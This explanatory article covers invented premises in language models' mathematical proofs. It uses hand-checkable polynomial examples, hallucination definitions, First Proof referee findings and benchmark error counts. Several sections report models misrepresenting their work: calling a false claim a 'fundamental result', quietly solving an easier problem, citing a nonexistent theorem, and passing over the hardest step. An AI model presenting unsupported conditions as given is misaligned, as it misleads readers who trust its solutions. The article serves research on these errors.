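# Invented premises in language models' mathematical reasoning

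## What is an invented premise, and how does it differ from a wrong fact?

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large collections of text to predict what text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them to solve mathematical problems. Some of their solutions rely on an invented premise, which is a condition that the problem never states but the solution treats as given, such as the degree of a polynomial or the sign of a number. Unlike better-known errors such as wrong dates and nonexistent citations, an invented premise need not involve any false statement about the world.

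Models often write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the steps that guide a model from the question to the answer. At first, users had to ask for these steps, either by showing the model a few worked solutions or by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. Reasoning models, of which OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples, write a long chain of thought without being asked. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and a reward makes successful ways of answering more likely. In mathematics, developers often use an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right.

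A chain of thought is generated text like any other output. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports, caution that it is not necessarily a transcript of the hidden computation. To check whether a solution relies on some condition, a reader therefore has to look for a step that would fail without it, not just for a sentence that states it.

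A given is a condition that the problem states. An invented premise is a condition that a solution relies on even though it is not a given, does not follow from the givens, and is neither proved nor marked as an assumption in the solution. A remark that no later step uses is not a premise. A condition that follows from the givens is not invented, even if the writer skips the derivation; the omission is careless but does not invalidate the result. A solver who writes "assuming that P is quadratic" and keeps that condition attached to the answer has not invented a premise either, because the solver has openly answered a narrower question.

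### Two constructed examples

The following two problems are constructed examples, not taken from a test or a model's output, and are small enough to check by hand.

In the three-values problem, P is a polynomial with P(0) = 1, P(1) = 2 and P(2) = 5, and the task is to find P(3). A solver who takes P to be quadratic writes P(x) = ax² + bx + 1, since P(0) = 1. The other two values give a + b = 1 and 4a + 2b = 4, hence a = 1 and b = 0. So P(x) = x² + 1 and P(3) = 10. The algebra is correct and the polynomial fits all three values, but the problem contains no degree. Take any real number c and consider

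x² + 1 + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2).

The added term vanishes at 0, 1 and 2, so this polynomial satisfies the same three givens. At 3 the added term equals 6c, so the polynomial's value is 10 + 6c. The answer would be 16 if c = 1 and 4 if c = −1, and a suitable c produces any real number. Such a problem is underdetermined, meaning that its givens do not fix a single answer. The appropriate response is abstention, which means declining to give an answer, saying what is missing, or asking for it. A solver may add that P(3) = 10 if the degree is at most 2.

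The problem is to find all real polynomials with P(x²) = P(x)². The solver again assumes that P is quadratic, say ax² + bx + d with a ≠ 0. The left side is then ax⁴ + bx² + d, and on the right side the coefficients of x⁴, x³ and x² are a², 2ab and b² + 2ad. Comparing the two sides gives a = 1, then b = 0, then d = 0, so the solver reports x² as the only solution. Substitution confirms that x² is a solution, since both sides equal x⁴, but not that it is the only one. Every power xⁿ with n ≥ 0, such as 1 or x³, also works, as does the zero polynomial.

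There are no other solutions, and the proof needs no assumption about the degree. If P is not zero, let n be its degree and a its leading coefficient. Comparing leading terms gives a = a², so a = 1, and P(x) = xⁿ + R(x), where R is zero or has degree lower than n. Substituting this into the equation and cancelling x²ⁿ gives R(x²) = 2xⁿR(x) + R(x)². If R were nonzero, with degree k < n, the left side would have degree 2k and the right side would have degree n + k, which is larger. So R is zero and P(x) = xⁿ.

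The same invented premise, "P has degree 2", thus leads to a definite answer in the three-values problem, which doesn't have one, and to a special case presented as the general solution in the functional equation.

An invented premise can still lead to the right answer. Suppose the three-values problem asked instead for the remainder of P on division by x(x − 1)(x − 2). Every polynomial with the three given values leaves the remainder x² + 1, because its difference from x² + 1 vanishes at 0, 1 and 2. A solver who assumes that P is quadratic finds P(x) = x² + 1, which is its own remainder. The answer is right, but the reasoning holds for only one of the infinitely many polynomials with those values. A marker who compares only final answers would give this solution full credit.

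### When an assumption is legitimate

Mathematical writing is full of assumptions that no problem states, and most of them are harmless. An argument that derives a conclusion C from the givens and an assumption A proves only that C holds if A does. This suggests testing an assumption by checking whether the solution still asserts C once A is removed. If the solution drops C too, or asserts only "if A, then C", the solver has claimed no more than the argument supports. If it still asserts C without qualification, it needs a reason why A could be dropped, which the accepted techniques of proof all supply.

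A case split also covers the alternatives to each assumption. The proof for the functional equation handles the zero polynomial and then every other P. These cases cover every possibility, so the final list of solutions doesn't depend on assuming either one. The faulty solution can be seen as a case split that stops after one case.

Proof by contradiction introduces an assumption in order to refute it. Supposing that R is nonzero leads to an equation between two polynomials of different degree, so the proof concludes that R is zero.

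"Without loss of generality" is harder to judge, because the writer often leaves out the reason that justifies it. Usually the reason is symmetry. If a statement about two numbers x and y stays the same when x and y are swapped, a proof may assume x ≤ y, since the other case follows by renaming. An inequality about a²b + b²c + c²a has less symmetry. The expression keeps its value when a is replaced by b, b by c and c by a, so a proof may assume that a is the largest of the three numbers. But swapping only a and b changes the expression, so the further assumption that b ≥ c would be an invented premise, and the proof would miss half of the possible orderings.

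Whether a condition is invented also depends on the problem. In the functional equation, "the leading coefficient of P is 1" follows for nonzero P, because the leading coefficient a must satisfy a = a². In the three-values problem, the same condition is invented, because the problem neither states nor implies it.

Conventions are the hardest assumptions to classify. A solver who reads "polynomial" as "polynomial with real coefficients" has added something, but few mathematicians would object. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) offers a workable rule. The paper concerns autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematics into a language such as Lean, in which a computer checks every step of a formal proof. Its marking rules permit an assumption that only puts the problem in its subject's standard setting, which the problem and its textbook take for granted. An assumption that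 requires more of the problem's own objects, such as an extra property, a smaller domain or a stronger hypothesis, counts as an added condition. Writing x > 0 where the problem has x ≥ 0 is a major inconsistency under these rules, because it changes which theorem the formal text states.

By this rule, the degree in the three-values problem is an added condition because it is an extra property of a given object. In a course on interpolation, giving three values and asking for a fourth may well be a conventional way to ask for the polynomial of lowest degree, which gives the answer 10. The solution can then mention the convention in half a sentence, so that a reader who does not share it knows what the answer depends on.

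Some prompts and grading schemes rely on the same distinction between declared and concealed assumptions. *Audit-of-Understanding* (2025) instructs the model to answer only from assumptions that an earlier audit labelled as supported. If a critical one is missing, the model is told to give a conditional answer or explain why no exact answer is possible. The evaluation platform MathArena, described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), includes a test in which models are given false statements to prove. The judge separately assesses whether the response flags the statement as incorrect, whether it adds an assumption without pointing out that the statement would otherwise be false, and whether it slips an assumption into the middle of a proof.

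A model has to keep declaring an assumption for as long as it uses a result that depends on it. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reproduces a conversation in which a user gives the small model Qwen3-4B a school word problem one piece at a time. The problem asks how much money a man makes from planks, but the user has so far said only that the tree is 80 feet tall. The model states that it is assuming a cylinder 10 inches in diameter and calculates a volume of about 44 cubic feet. In the next turn, the user adds that 80% of the tree is usable, and the model multiplies the 44 cubic feet by 0.8 without repeating that it had added the diameter itself. From then on, it treats the made-up number as given. The second reply therefore fails the test above, although the first passes it.

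### Why checking facts does not find it

"Hallucination" is the common word for output that a model presents as true or as given when neither the world nor the input supports it. The usual division of hallucinations into failures of faithfulness and failures of factuality predates today's chatbots. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines faithfulness as staying consistent with the provided source, and ties factuality to world knowledge. It also mentions earlier work that took the source as the "fact", which makes the two notions the same.

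Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) applied the division to current systems in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*. A factual hallucination is a false statement about the world, such as the claim that Thomas Edison invented the telephone. A faithfulness hallucination contradicts the text the model received or isn't supported by it. Their example is a summary that places the source of the Nile in the mountain ranges of central Africa, when the supplied text places it in the Great Lakes region. A true statement can also be unfaithful. In an example from *FaithBench* (2024), if a passage states that water has a smell, a summary with the sentence "water is odorless" is a hallucination by the faithfulness standard, although it is correct according to common knowledge.

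An invented premise belongs on the faithfulness side. No outside source can confirm or refute that P has degree 2, because P exists only in the problem, and the problem doesn't give its degree. Huang and colleagues report an older pair of terms, in which an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while the source neither supports nor contradicts an extrinsic one. By that definition, an invented premise is extrinsic. However, *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) defines extrinsic content as content that contradicts the training data or reality. An invented degree contradicts neither, so it isn't extrinsic by this second definition.

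Much of the work against hallucination targets facts. Retrieval-augmented generation fetches documents and adds them to the model's input, and citation checks compare claims with the works cited for them. In the faulty solution of the three-values problem, the statements to be checked are all true: three values determine a polynomial of degree at most 2, x² + 1 takes the values 1, 2 and 5, and three squared plus one is ten. A reference to a textbook on interpolation would also be genuine. The error is that the theorem requires a bound on the degree and the problem doesn't give one. Outside documents can't reveal this because they don't contain the problem's list of givens. A search could even make things worse by turning up an exercise with the same three values that specifies a quadratic.

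The survey *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between knowledge-based and logic-based hallucinations, based on what helps against them. Retrieval helps when knowledge is missing or misused, and methods that strengthen reasoning help with invalid inference and inappropriate conclusions.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) explains more exactly why retrieval falls short. In its framework, every evaluation assumes a reference world, which determines what is true; a view, which is the part of that world the model can see; and a policy for handling conflicts between sources. Each claim in an output is then true, false or unknown. Retrieval widens the view, which helps when the reference world consists mainly of individual facts in external documents, but not when the model has to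 infer something. In the three-values problem, the view is already complete because the model sees every given.

The framework can also miss an invented premise. Suppose the reference world for the three-values problem consists of all polynomials with the three given values. "P has degree 2" is true of one of them and false of the others, so its status is unknown. But Liu and colleagues define an output as hallucinated only if at least one of its claims is false, and they warn against automatically counting unknown claims as hallucinations. Read strictly, their definition covers neither the bare claim about the degree nor "P(3) = 10". The implied claim that the given values determine the degree and P(3) is false, but an evaluator has to extract it from the solution before judging it. This problem doesn't arise with the functional equation, where the stated claim "x² is the only solution"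 is false because x³ is another.

Yu and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining hallucination as generated content that lacks support under the task's stated reference frame. When a task requires support from a supplied document, a lack of support there is enough to establish the failure, whereas failing to find a source in an open search of the world proves nothing. This definition fits invented premises better because a mathematical problem resembles a task with a supplied document. A solver may use the givens and established mathematics, and anything beyond them lacks support even if it is true.

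### The dispute over the word

Some researchers who study faulty mathematical reasoning would not call an invented premise a hallucination, and those who do often use the word much more broadly.

In its broadest use, "hallucination" covers any chain of thought that is fluent, persuasive and wrong. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, call this "reasoning hallucination". They argue for a separate term because an error embedded in a coherent structure is harder to detect than an isolated false statement and more likely to win a reader's trust. Others apply "hallucination" to single steps. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) includes a prompt for finding the earliest "hallucinated sentence" in a solution. One of its examples gives a length as AB = 5 when the problem states AB = 3, and another gets the derivative of x³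 − 3x wrong. *HalluScope* (2026), which covers models that also process images, includes logical and calculation errors among its "reasoning-level" hallucinations. Huang and colleagues had already classified an arithmetic error, 8 divided by 2 giving 3, as a faithfulness hallucination because the step is inconsistent with the one before it.

This usage has some merit, because a bad derivative and an invented degree do equal harm to a reader who relies on the solution, and a detector that looks for the first point of failure does not need to distinguish between them. However, the word then means little more than "convincing mistake".

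Narrower terms cover hallucinations that concern inference. One is Li and colleagues' logic-based hallucination, but an invented premise fits this category somewhat awkwardly, because every inference in the three-values problem is valid once the degree is assumed. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "procedural hallucination" for a response whose statements are all correct but which the model reached through flawed reasoning or without a proper basis. The remainder problem, with its right answer and unfounded quadratic, seems to be an instance. However, the paper's formula sets a different condition, that no training example supports any of the statements, and a routine calculation with polynomials would hardly meet it.

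*Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?* (2023), an early study, started from the usual definition of hallucination as content that contradicts common sense or current facts. For logic puzzles, it widened the definition to include using facts that contradict the context or that the context does not verify. The last case is an invented premise, though the paper does not use that term.

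Other papers do not use the word. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) use the term "reasoning failures" in their survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) has a class of error called "Introducing Conditions not in the Problem Statement", alongside classes for ignored conditions and misapplied theorems. Graders of proofs use similar categories, such as the "Unjustified Assumption" of *AdvancedMathBench* (2026). These papers treat an invented premise as one reasoning error among several, and their labels describe the error precisely without implying a theory of its cause.

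Yu and colleagues combine the two approaches by keeping "hallucination" as the general term and recording unsupported premises separately from invalid inferences. They separate the two because the repair starts in a different place: at the source of the value if the value is unsupported, or at the faulty step if only the arithmetic is wrong. The three-values problem needs the first kind of repair, since its arithmetic is correct.

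The word "faithfulness" can also cause confusion. In research on chains of thought, it often means how well the displayed reasoning matches the process that actually determined the answer, rather than how well an output matches its source. *Catch Me If You Can* (2025) uses it this way, and counts an explanation as hallucinated if it scores high on plausibility and low on faithfulness. If a model wrote "I took P to be quadratic because that is the usual case", and that was its actual reason, the explanation would be faithful in this sense even though nothing in the problem supports the premise.

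The choice of word affects how to interpret reported rates. Liu and colleagues ask what a claim to have reduced hallucinations by 40% measures, and whether the improvement would carry over to another setting. A method that removes false citations may not reduce invented premises, and a rate of "reasoning hallucinations" may consist largely of arithmetic slips. Two papers may also count hallucinations differently. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work.

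Kim and colleagues want to reserve the word "hallucination" for confident incorrectness. A model that confidently answers 10 to the three-values problem meets their definition if the answer key lists "not determined". If the problem's writer also had a quadratic in mind and the key lists 10, the same answer counts as correct. In the remainder problem, the model's answer counts as correct under any key. A definition based only on answers therefore misses invented premises that lead to correct answers. Liu, Lu and Wei expressly include such cases in *Survey on Hallucination in Reasoning Large Language Model*, where they locate hallucination within the reasoning process.

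The word "invented" may also suggest an intent to deceive that the evidence does not support, since a human author who presents a condition as given when it is not looks deceitful. Yu and colleagues require evidence of strategic misrepresentation or goal-directed concealment before they call something deception, and a false or self-contradictory answer does not provide it. Likewise, "invented" in "invented premise" means that the problem does not give the condition, and implies no intention.

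People applying the same definition can still disagree. Two members of Yu and colleagues' laboratory independently labelled 48 complete chains of thought. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement), was 0.73 for invalid inferences and 0.65 for unsupported premises.

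## What forms do invented premises take in proofs, and how common are they?

An invented premise can lead to a correct answer, so researchers can measure how often models invent premises only by reading whole solutions. Most of the evidence comes from proofs, because graders of proofs have to find the step where the argument fails. Invented premises in proofs take at least four forms: an added condition, a theorem used outside its hypotheses, a false claim presented as established, and an easier problem substituted for the original.

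### One example of each form

The simplest form of invented premise is an added condition. In an example from *AdvancedMathBench*, a test suite from July 2026, a model assumes that a subspace F is finite-dimensional, although the problem does not limit its dimension. This assumption is convenient because finite-dimensional spaces are easier to work with. For instance, every finite-dimensional subspace of a normed space is closed, but an infinite-dimensional one may not be. A proof that relies on the assumption therefore leaves out the harder, infinite-dimensional cases.

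A theorem used outside its hypotheses is harder to spot, because the writer never mentions the condition that the theorem requires. An example comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on questions from unpublished research. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published the first ten questions in *First Proof* in February and later added comments on the answers of Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. Some answers to a question by Shmuel Weinberger relied on the invented premise that a rule about the Euler characteristic also holds for shapes built from infinitely many pieces. For a shape built from finitely many pieces, this number is vertices minus edges plus faces, and so on through the higher dimensions. If one such shape covers another two-to-one, it has twice as many pieces of each kind and therefore twice the Euler characteristic. With infinitely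 many pieces, the number can't be calculated this way. Mathematicians can often still define it in another way, but the doubling rule may then fail. Weinberger describes a two-to-one cover in which both shapes have Euler characteristic 1.

A proof can also include a false claim presented as common knowledge. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, gave three of the First Proof questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model. In one answer, the model falsely asserted that two probability measures were equivalent and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", with no proof or citation.

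In the fourth example, which comes from Paul Nelson's First Proof question, the model solved an easier problem in place of the original. Nelson asks whether a single function W works for every object π of a certain kind. In some attempts, the model chose a different W for each π, which is a much easier task with a well-known solution. If a solution assumes that W may depend on π without saying so, it relies on an invented premise. Nelson notes that some answers included a statement that they solved a weaker problem. Those answers are incomplete, but they do not present the assumption as part of the original problem.

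Some replacements fall outside the definition because the model answers a different problem instead of adding a condition to the original one. For example, Lauren Williams asked about the "interpolation" versions of two families of polynomials, and the models often answered for the ordinary versions, a problem that an earlier paper had already solved.

### The false equivalence

The false "fundamental result" shows how a single premise can determine a proof's conclusion. Martin Hairer's question concerns the Φ⁴₃ measure, μ, a probability measure on random fields in three dimensions that comes from quantum field theory. Adding a fixed smooth function, not identically zero, to every field turns μ into a shifted measure, Tμ. Hairer asks whether μ and Tμ are equivalent, meaning that they assign probability zero to the same sets. They are not, because some set has probability 1 under one measure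 and 0 under the other.

The model compared μ with the Gaussian free field measure ν, which describes a field without interaction. With ~ for "is equivalent to", the argument is in essence this: by a theorem of Cameron and Martin, ν ~ Tν for every smooth shift. If μ ~ ν, then shifting both measures gives Tμ ~ Tν, and therefore

Tμ ~ Tν ~ ν ~ μ.

Every inference is valid, but the premise μ ~ ν, which holds in two dimensions, is false in three. It is also stronger than the equivalence in the question, since it implies the answer "yes". Unlike the degree in the three-values problem, this premise contradicts established mathematics, so a reader could refute it with the help of an expert or a textbook. A citation check would still miss it, because the model cited nothing for it.

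Hairer's comments in the First Proof report confirm that in the tests there too, a model took the false equivalence as a premise and correctly deduced the wrong answer from it. The words "fundamental result" come from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also attach them to the earlier case, but Hairer does not report them. Hairer also describes a failure in which ChatGPT 5.2 Pro cited an unpublished note as a detailed proof. The note contains only a short sketch, though the result the model took from it is true.

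Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also overstate the First Proof systems' failures by describing the systems as consistently wrong. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues judged the best answer to the ninth question essentially correct, and the best answer to the tenth was correct and needed less computation than the human solution. Their comments describe individual attempts, mostly the best ones, and include no count of errors by type.

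### Eight proofs read by hand

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee use these comments to distinguish four failure modes. "Citation fabrication" means inventing papers, lemmas or attributions. "Premise smuggling" means asserting a nontrivial claim without proof or citation, usually in words that make it sound like background knowledge. "Silent problem reformulation" means switching to an easier problem without saying so. A "local-to-global compatibility gap" occurs when each local step of a construction is correct but nobody has checked that the pieces fit together.

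These failure modes can overlap. One example of a compatibility gap comes from a question by Mohammed Abouzaid about smoothing a surface made of flat faces. The model correctly handled the region around each vertex and then had to join the pieces. According to Abouzaid, one answer asserted that the edges and the vertices have disjoint neighbourhoods, which is impossible because every edge ends in a vertex. The gap in that proof is therefore also a false premise.

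For their own test, they gave questions 1, 2 and 5 to Gemini 2.5 Flash three times each. They lost one run to a quota error, and none of the remaining eight proofs reached a correct result. Before trying an automatic premise audit, they read the proofs by hand and found that all eight depended on at least one unsupported claim. They confirmed no fabricated citations among the proofs' 22 references, but six remained unverified.

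Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's abstract states that every proof presented an invented premise as a "fundamental result" or a "standard argument", but their run-by-run account describes such language in only four of the eight proofs. The other four applied a result or formula outside its proper setting without comment. One of these applied a theorem about a certain integral to a modified integral, although the question was about the effect of the modification. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee suspect that such unannounced errors are more common in stronger models, which have more theorems available to misapply, but eight proofs by one model cannot test this.

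The eight-out-of-eight result does not give a rate for proofs in general. The sample covers only three questions, and because the runs are paired, it contains fewer than eight independent observations. Even eight independent proofs would be compatible with a true rate as low as about 63%. The selection of questions matters more than the sample size. The two researchers chose these questions because the First Proof comments had already identified them as cases of fabricated citations or smuggled premises, and they used a weaker model than the ones tested in First Proof. Some of the unsupported claims may also be true but lack a derivation, such as the statement in one proof that a result "follows directly from the definition".

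### What referees found in stronger systems

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) conducted a larger and more careful review of proofs by models from spring 2026. They ran four AI systems on ten new research problems and had about 30 experts referee the 39 resulting solutions, with at least two reports on each. The referees did not know which system had written which proof. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, the only one of the four that was a single model with a plain prompt, passed on five problems. Each of its other five solutions depends on a key claim that it neither proves nor supports with a suitable source.

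Not all of these five claims are invented premises, and together they show what the definition includes and excludes. The clearest case is problem 5, about random processes. The proof required a property to hold at every starting point, but the theorem the model cited guarantees it only almost everywhere (outside a set of probability zero). This difference was the central difficulty of the problem, and the referees thought a non-expert could easily miss the error.

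In problem 4, the model quoted a theorem from a paper by the problem's own author and deduced the desired result in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem. The quoted statement is essentially equivalent to the problem, so the argument is circular. The attribution is a factual hallucination, but the theorem may well be true. In problem 10, the model only cited a paper where a proof was needed. The referees thought its strategy would work with significant extra arguments at that point. In problem 3, nobody yet knows whether one of the two unsupported lemmas can be proved, because even a slightly weaker version would imply a form of an open conjecture.

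For problem 8, the model wrote at length about easy material but covered the crucial step in a vague paragraph about standard arguments, which the referees found insufficient. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues note that the reports repeatedly describe systems treating routine steps in detail and passing over the hardest ones. A reader who checks only a sample of steps is therefore likely to check routine ones and miss the hardest.

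The prompt may have contributed. OpenAI instructed ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to prove or carefully cite every intermediate statement, which should discourage unsupported claims. But it also told the model not to return until it had a complete proof, which leaves little room to abstain. Two of the other systems used the same underlying model inside a larger program and sometimes reported failure. On problem 4, one reduced the task to an inequality and made clear that it had not proved the main result. On problem 5, the other listed sufficient conditions and noted that it had not verified them. The referees rightly rejected both solutions, but neither presented the missing part as given. The number of rejected proofs is therefore a poor measure of the number of invented premises.

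### ProverBench and its error counts

ProverBench, the proof-writing half of *AdvancedMathBench*, provides a count of invented premises. The other half, VerifierBench, tests how well models judge proofs. Of ProverBench's 245 problems, 200 come from undergraduate exams and textbooks, and 45 are at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. The researchers filtered out easy problems, and experts checked the problem statements and reference solutions.

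They graded the proofs with a language model that they had trained on about 2,000 expert annotations and on repaired proofs. This verifier judged each proof eight times, and a proof counted as correct only if it passed every time. On proofs outside its training data, the verifier accepted 79% of the valid ones and rejected 85% of the invalid ones. Some of the reported failures may therefore be valid proofs, though perhaps fewer than these figures suggest, because the researchers chose test proofs that were hard to judge.

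GPT-5.5-xhigh, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, did best of the eleven model configurations, scoring 64.5% on the undergraduate problems and 48.9% on the doctoral ones. Claude Opus 4.8 followed with 59.0% and 40.0%. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, a much smaller open model, scored 27.0% and 16.7%. The researchers assigned a single failure type to each failure by GPT-5.5-xhigh and Intern-S2-Preview-35B.

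| Type of error | GPT-5.5-xhigh | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong aim, such as disproving a true statement | 27 | 36 |
| Problem misread | 14 | 12 |
| Condition added | 10 | 16 |
| Theorem misapplied | 2 | 1 |
| Unjustified leap | 13 | 41 |
| Circular reasoning | 4 | 11 |
| False mathematical claim | 8 | 18 |
| Computational error | 1 | 11 |
| Incomplete argument or wrong internal reference | 2 | 18 |
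| Other | 13 | 13 |
| All failures | 94 | 177 |

*AdvancedMathBench* groups added conditions and misapplied theorems as "assumption errors". These errors make up 12 of GPT-5.5-xhigh's 94 failures (13%) and 17 of Intern-S2-Preview's 177 (10%). For both models, nearly all of them are added conditions.

The share of all attempts depends on how many attempts produced these failures. Each model normally answered every problem four times, and the scores are averages over those answers. GPT-5.5-xhigh's scores correspond to 71 failures per pass on the undergraduate problems and 23 on the doctoral ones, or exactly 94 in total. If the 94 failures do come from one pass over the 245 problems, the model added a condition in 10 of 245 attempts, or 4%, and made an assumption error of either kind in 5%. Allowing for chance, the first figure could be anywhere from roughly 2% to 7%. For Intern-S2-Preview,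 the same calculation gives 7% for both kinds together, but this estimate is rougher because the model's scores imply about 184 failures per pass, not 177.

Four percent is a low estimate, because failures in several other rows can also involve invented premises. In *AdvancedMathBench*, for example, one proof labelled "problem misinterpretation" replaces |x| > M with x > M, which in effect adds the condition that x is positive. An example of an unjustified leap is a proof that assumes, without argument, that a subspace splits into parts in a convenient way. Circular proofs and false claims can also rely on invented premises, as the First Proof cases show. If every failure in these four rows involved an invented premise, the total for GPT-5.5-xhigh would rise from 12 to 51, or about a fifth of all attempts. That is surely too many, since some leaps skip over true statements, but the counts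 do not allow a more precise estimate within this range.

### Why the rates differ

The two rates, 4% of attempts and eight proofs out of eight, differ partly because the studies used different definitions. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee looked for any unsupported claim that the argument depended on, while the ProverBench label requires a condition that is absent from the problem. Studies from 2025 show how much the measured rate depends on such wording, though the models they tested are now old.

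*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reasoning models on 200 proof problems from school to undergraduate level. Accuracy ranged from 14% to just under 60%. "Hidden assumption" was one of four types of error that dominated the failures. The paper regards it as a form of hallucination because the model uses conditions that nobody provided, but defines it as applying a theorem or operation whose hypotheses the proof has not established, such as differentiating a function that is only known to be continuous. ProverBench labels that error a misapplied theorem, and reports two cases for GPT-5.5-xhigh and one for Intern-S2-Preview. Comparing the two studies by category name would wrongly suggest that the error had almost vanished or had turned into a different one.

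In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) had people assess five language models' solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist problems. "Inventing wrong facts" was the most frequent error for four of the five models. This category covers nonexistent theorems, definitions and facts, so it includes many factual hallucinations but may leave out an added condition, such as one on a polynomial's degree.

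The number of labels allowed per proof also affects how many invented premises are counted. Guo and colleagues and Mahdavi and colleagues allowed several labels per solution, so their statistics could include an invented premise alongside a more serious error. With a single label, only the more serious error is recorded. For example, a ProverBench proof that tries to disprove a true statement and adds a condition along the way is counted once, presumably under its wrong aim.

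Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, used another rule. Their expert judges recorded only the first error in each solution, so they did not count any premise that a model invented after that. The judges graded eleven reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, with four attempts at each problem. One of their four error labels was "assumption", for unproven or incorrect assumptions that undermined later steps. Faulty logic was more common. In one assumption error, o3-mini assumed in a geometry proof, without stating it, that a point lies outside a circle when it does not.

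Their qualitative notes describe a case similar to the functional equation in the previous section. The fifth olympiad problem asks for all positive integers k with a certain divisibility property. The model QwQ correctly worked out that every even k has the property. It then invented a premise about the form of the answer, that the answer must itself be an integer, and wrongly gave 2 as its final answer.

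Some error schemes have no obvious category for invented premises. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 100 olympiad combinatorics problems and gave each unsuccessful proof one main reason for its failure. A "missing core mechanism" accounted for 41% and a "wrong mathematical target" for 20%. Added assumptions are not among the main categories. A proof that optimizes the wrong quantity because the model misread a constraint may contain an added assumption, but the statistics do not count such cases separately.

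Models fail more often on harder problems, but it is less clear whether they fail in different ways. Every model in ProverBench did worse on the doctoral problems than on the undergraduate ones. Guo and colleagues, however, found that the same four types of error dominated at every level of difficulty. Research problems may still be different, because a model cannot complete the proof by recalling a standard one and is more likely to need a claim it cannot support. The referees' reports fit this explanation but do not test it, because nobody has applied one set of labels to textbook and research proofs by the same model.

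Added conditions made up a similar share of both models' failures, 11% for GPT-5.5-xhigh and 9% for Intern-S2-Preview. The stronger model produced fewer of them in total because it failed about half as often. Leaps, false claims, calculation errors and incomplete arguments made up a smaller share of its failures, while wrong aims and misread problems made up a larger share. This suggests that better models invent fewer premises mainly because they solve more problems, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

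These error counts all cover models available by July 2026. For newer models, the third batch of First Proof provides scores. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that, after expert refereeing in autumn 2026, GPT-6 Astra had seven correct solutions out of ten and ProofCouncil, a system that calls several models, had nine. The scores don't show whether GPT-6 Astra's three failures were invented premises, honest gaps or ordinary mistakes. Siege, a system based on Claude Opus 5.5, had three correct solutions and declined to submit anything for five other problems. On the referees' scale, which runs from −1 to 1, each missing solution counted as 0, so a submitted proof could score lower than no submission.

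## What does a model do when the problem omits a condition it needs?

Graders of proofs find an invented premise only after a model has written it, and they may record a different error instead. Researchers can test for the behaviour more directly by taking a problem with exactly one answer and removing a condition that the answer depends on. The remaining conditions don't determine an answer, so a model that still gives a definite one without stating an assumption has either invented a premise or made an invalid step.

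### What counts as a missing premise

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define such problems formally. Let G be the givens of a problem, Q its question, and F(G, Q) the set of answers to Q that follow logically from G. Removing one given leaves a smaller set G′. The result is a missing-premise problem if

|F(G, Q)| = 1 and |F(G′, Q)| ≠ 1,

where the bars stand for the number of answers in the set. The full problem has exactly one valid answer, and the shortened problem does not. Since removing a given can't make new conclusions follow, "not exactly one" means none in this case. For example, removing "P has degree at most 2" from a complete problem leaves the three-values problem.

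A problem can also omit a condition that it doesn't need. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a collection of new problems written mainly by mathematicians, gives an example in which a polynomial f satisfies f(x + 1) = 2f(x) − 5x and f(f(x)) = 25x + 30, and the task is to find f(1). The problem doesn't state the degree of f, but the first equation shows that it is at most 1. If f had degree 2 or more and leading coefficient c, comparing leading terms would give c = 2c, which is impossible for a nonzero c. So f(x) = ax + b, and the same equation gives a = b = 5, so f(1) = 10. Anyone who deletes a condition to create a test problem therefore has to check that the answer depended on it.

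Fan and colleagues made most of their test problems by removing information from existing ones. From GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, they took problems with two or three numerical conditions, removed one condition at random and had people discard any problems that were still solvable, which left 582. From 500 competition problems in the MATH collection, they chose 58 by hand and removed a necessary premise from each. They made another 300 by joining the body of one word problem to the question of another. In one of these, a boy named Paco eats some of his cookies, and the question is how many pencils "she" has. For the last 50, they asked for the value of a formula, such as ln(a + b), without giving values for its variables.

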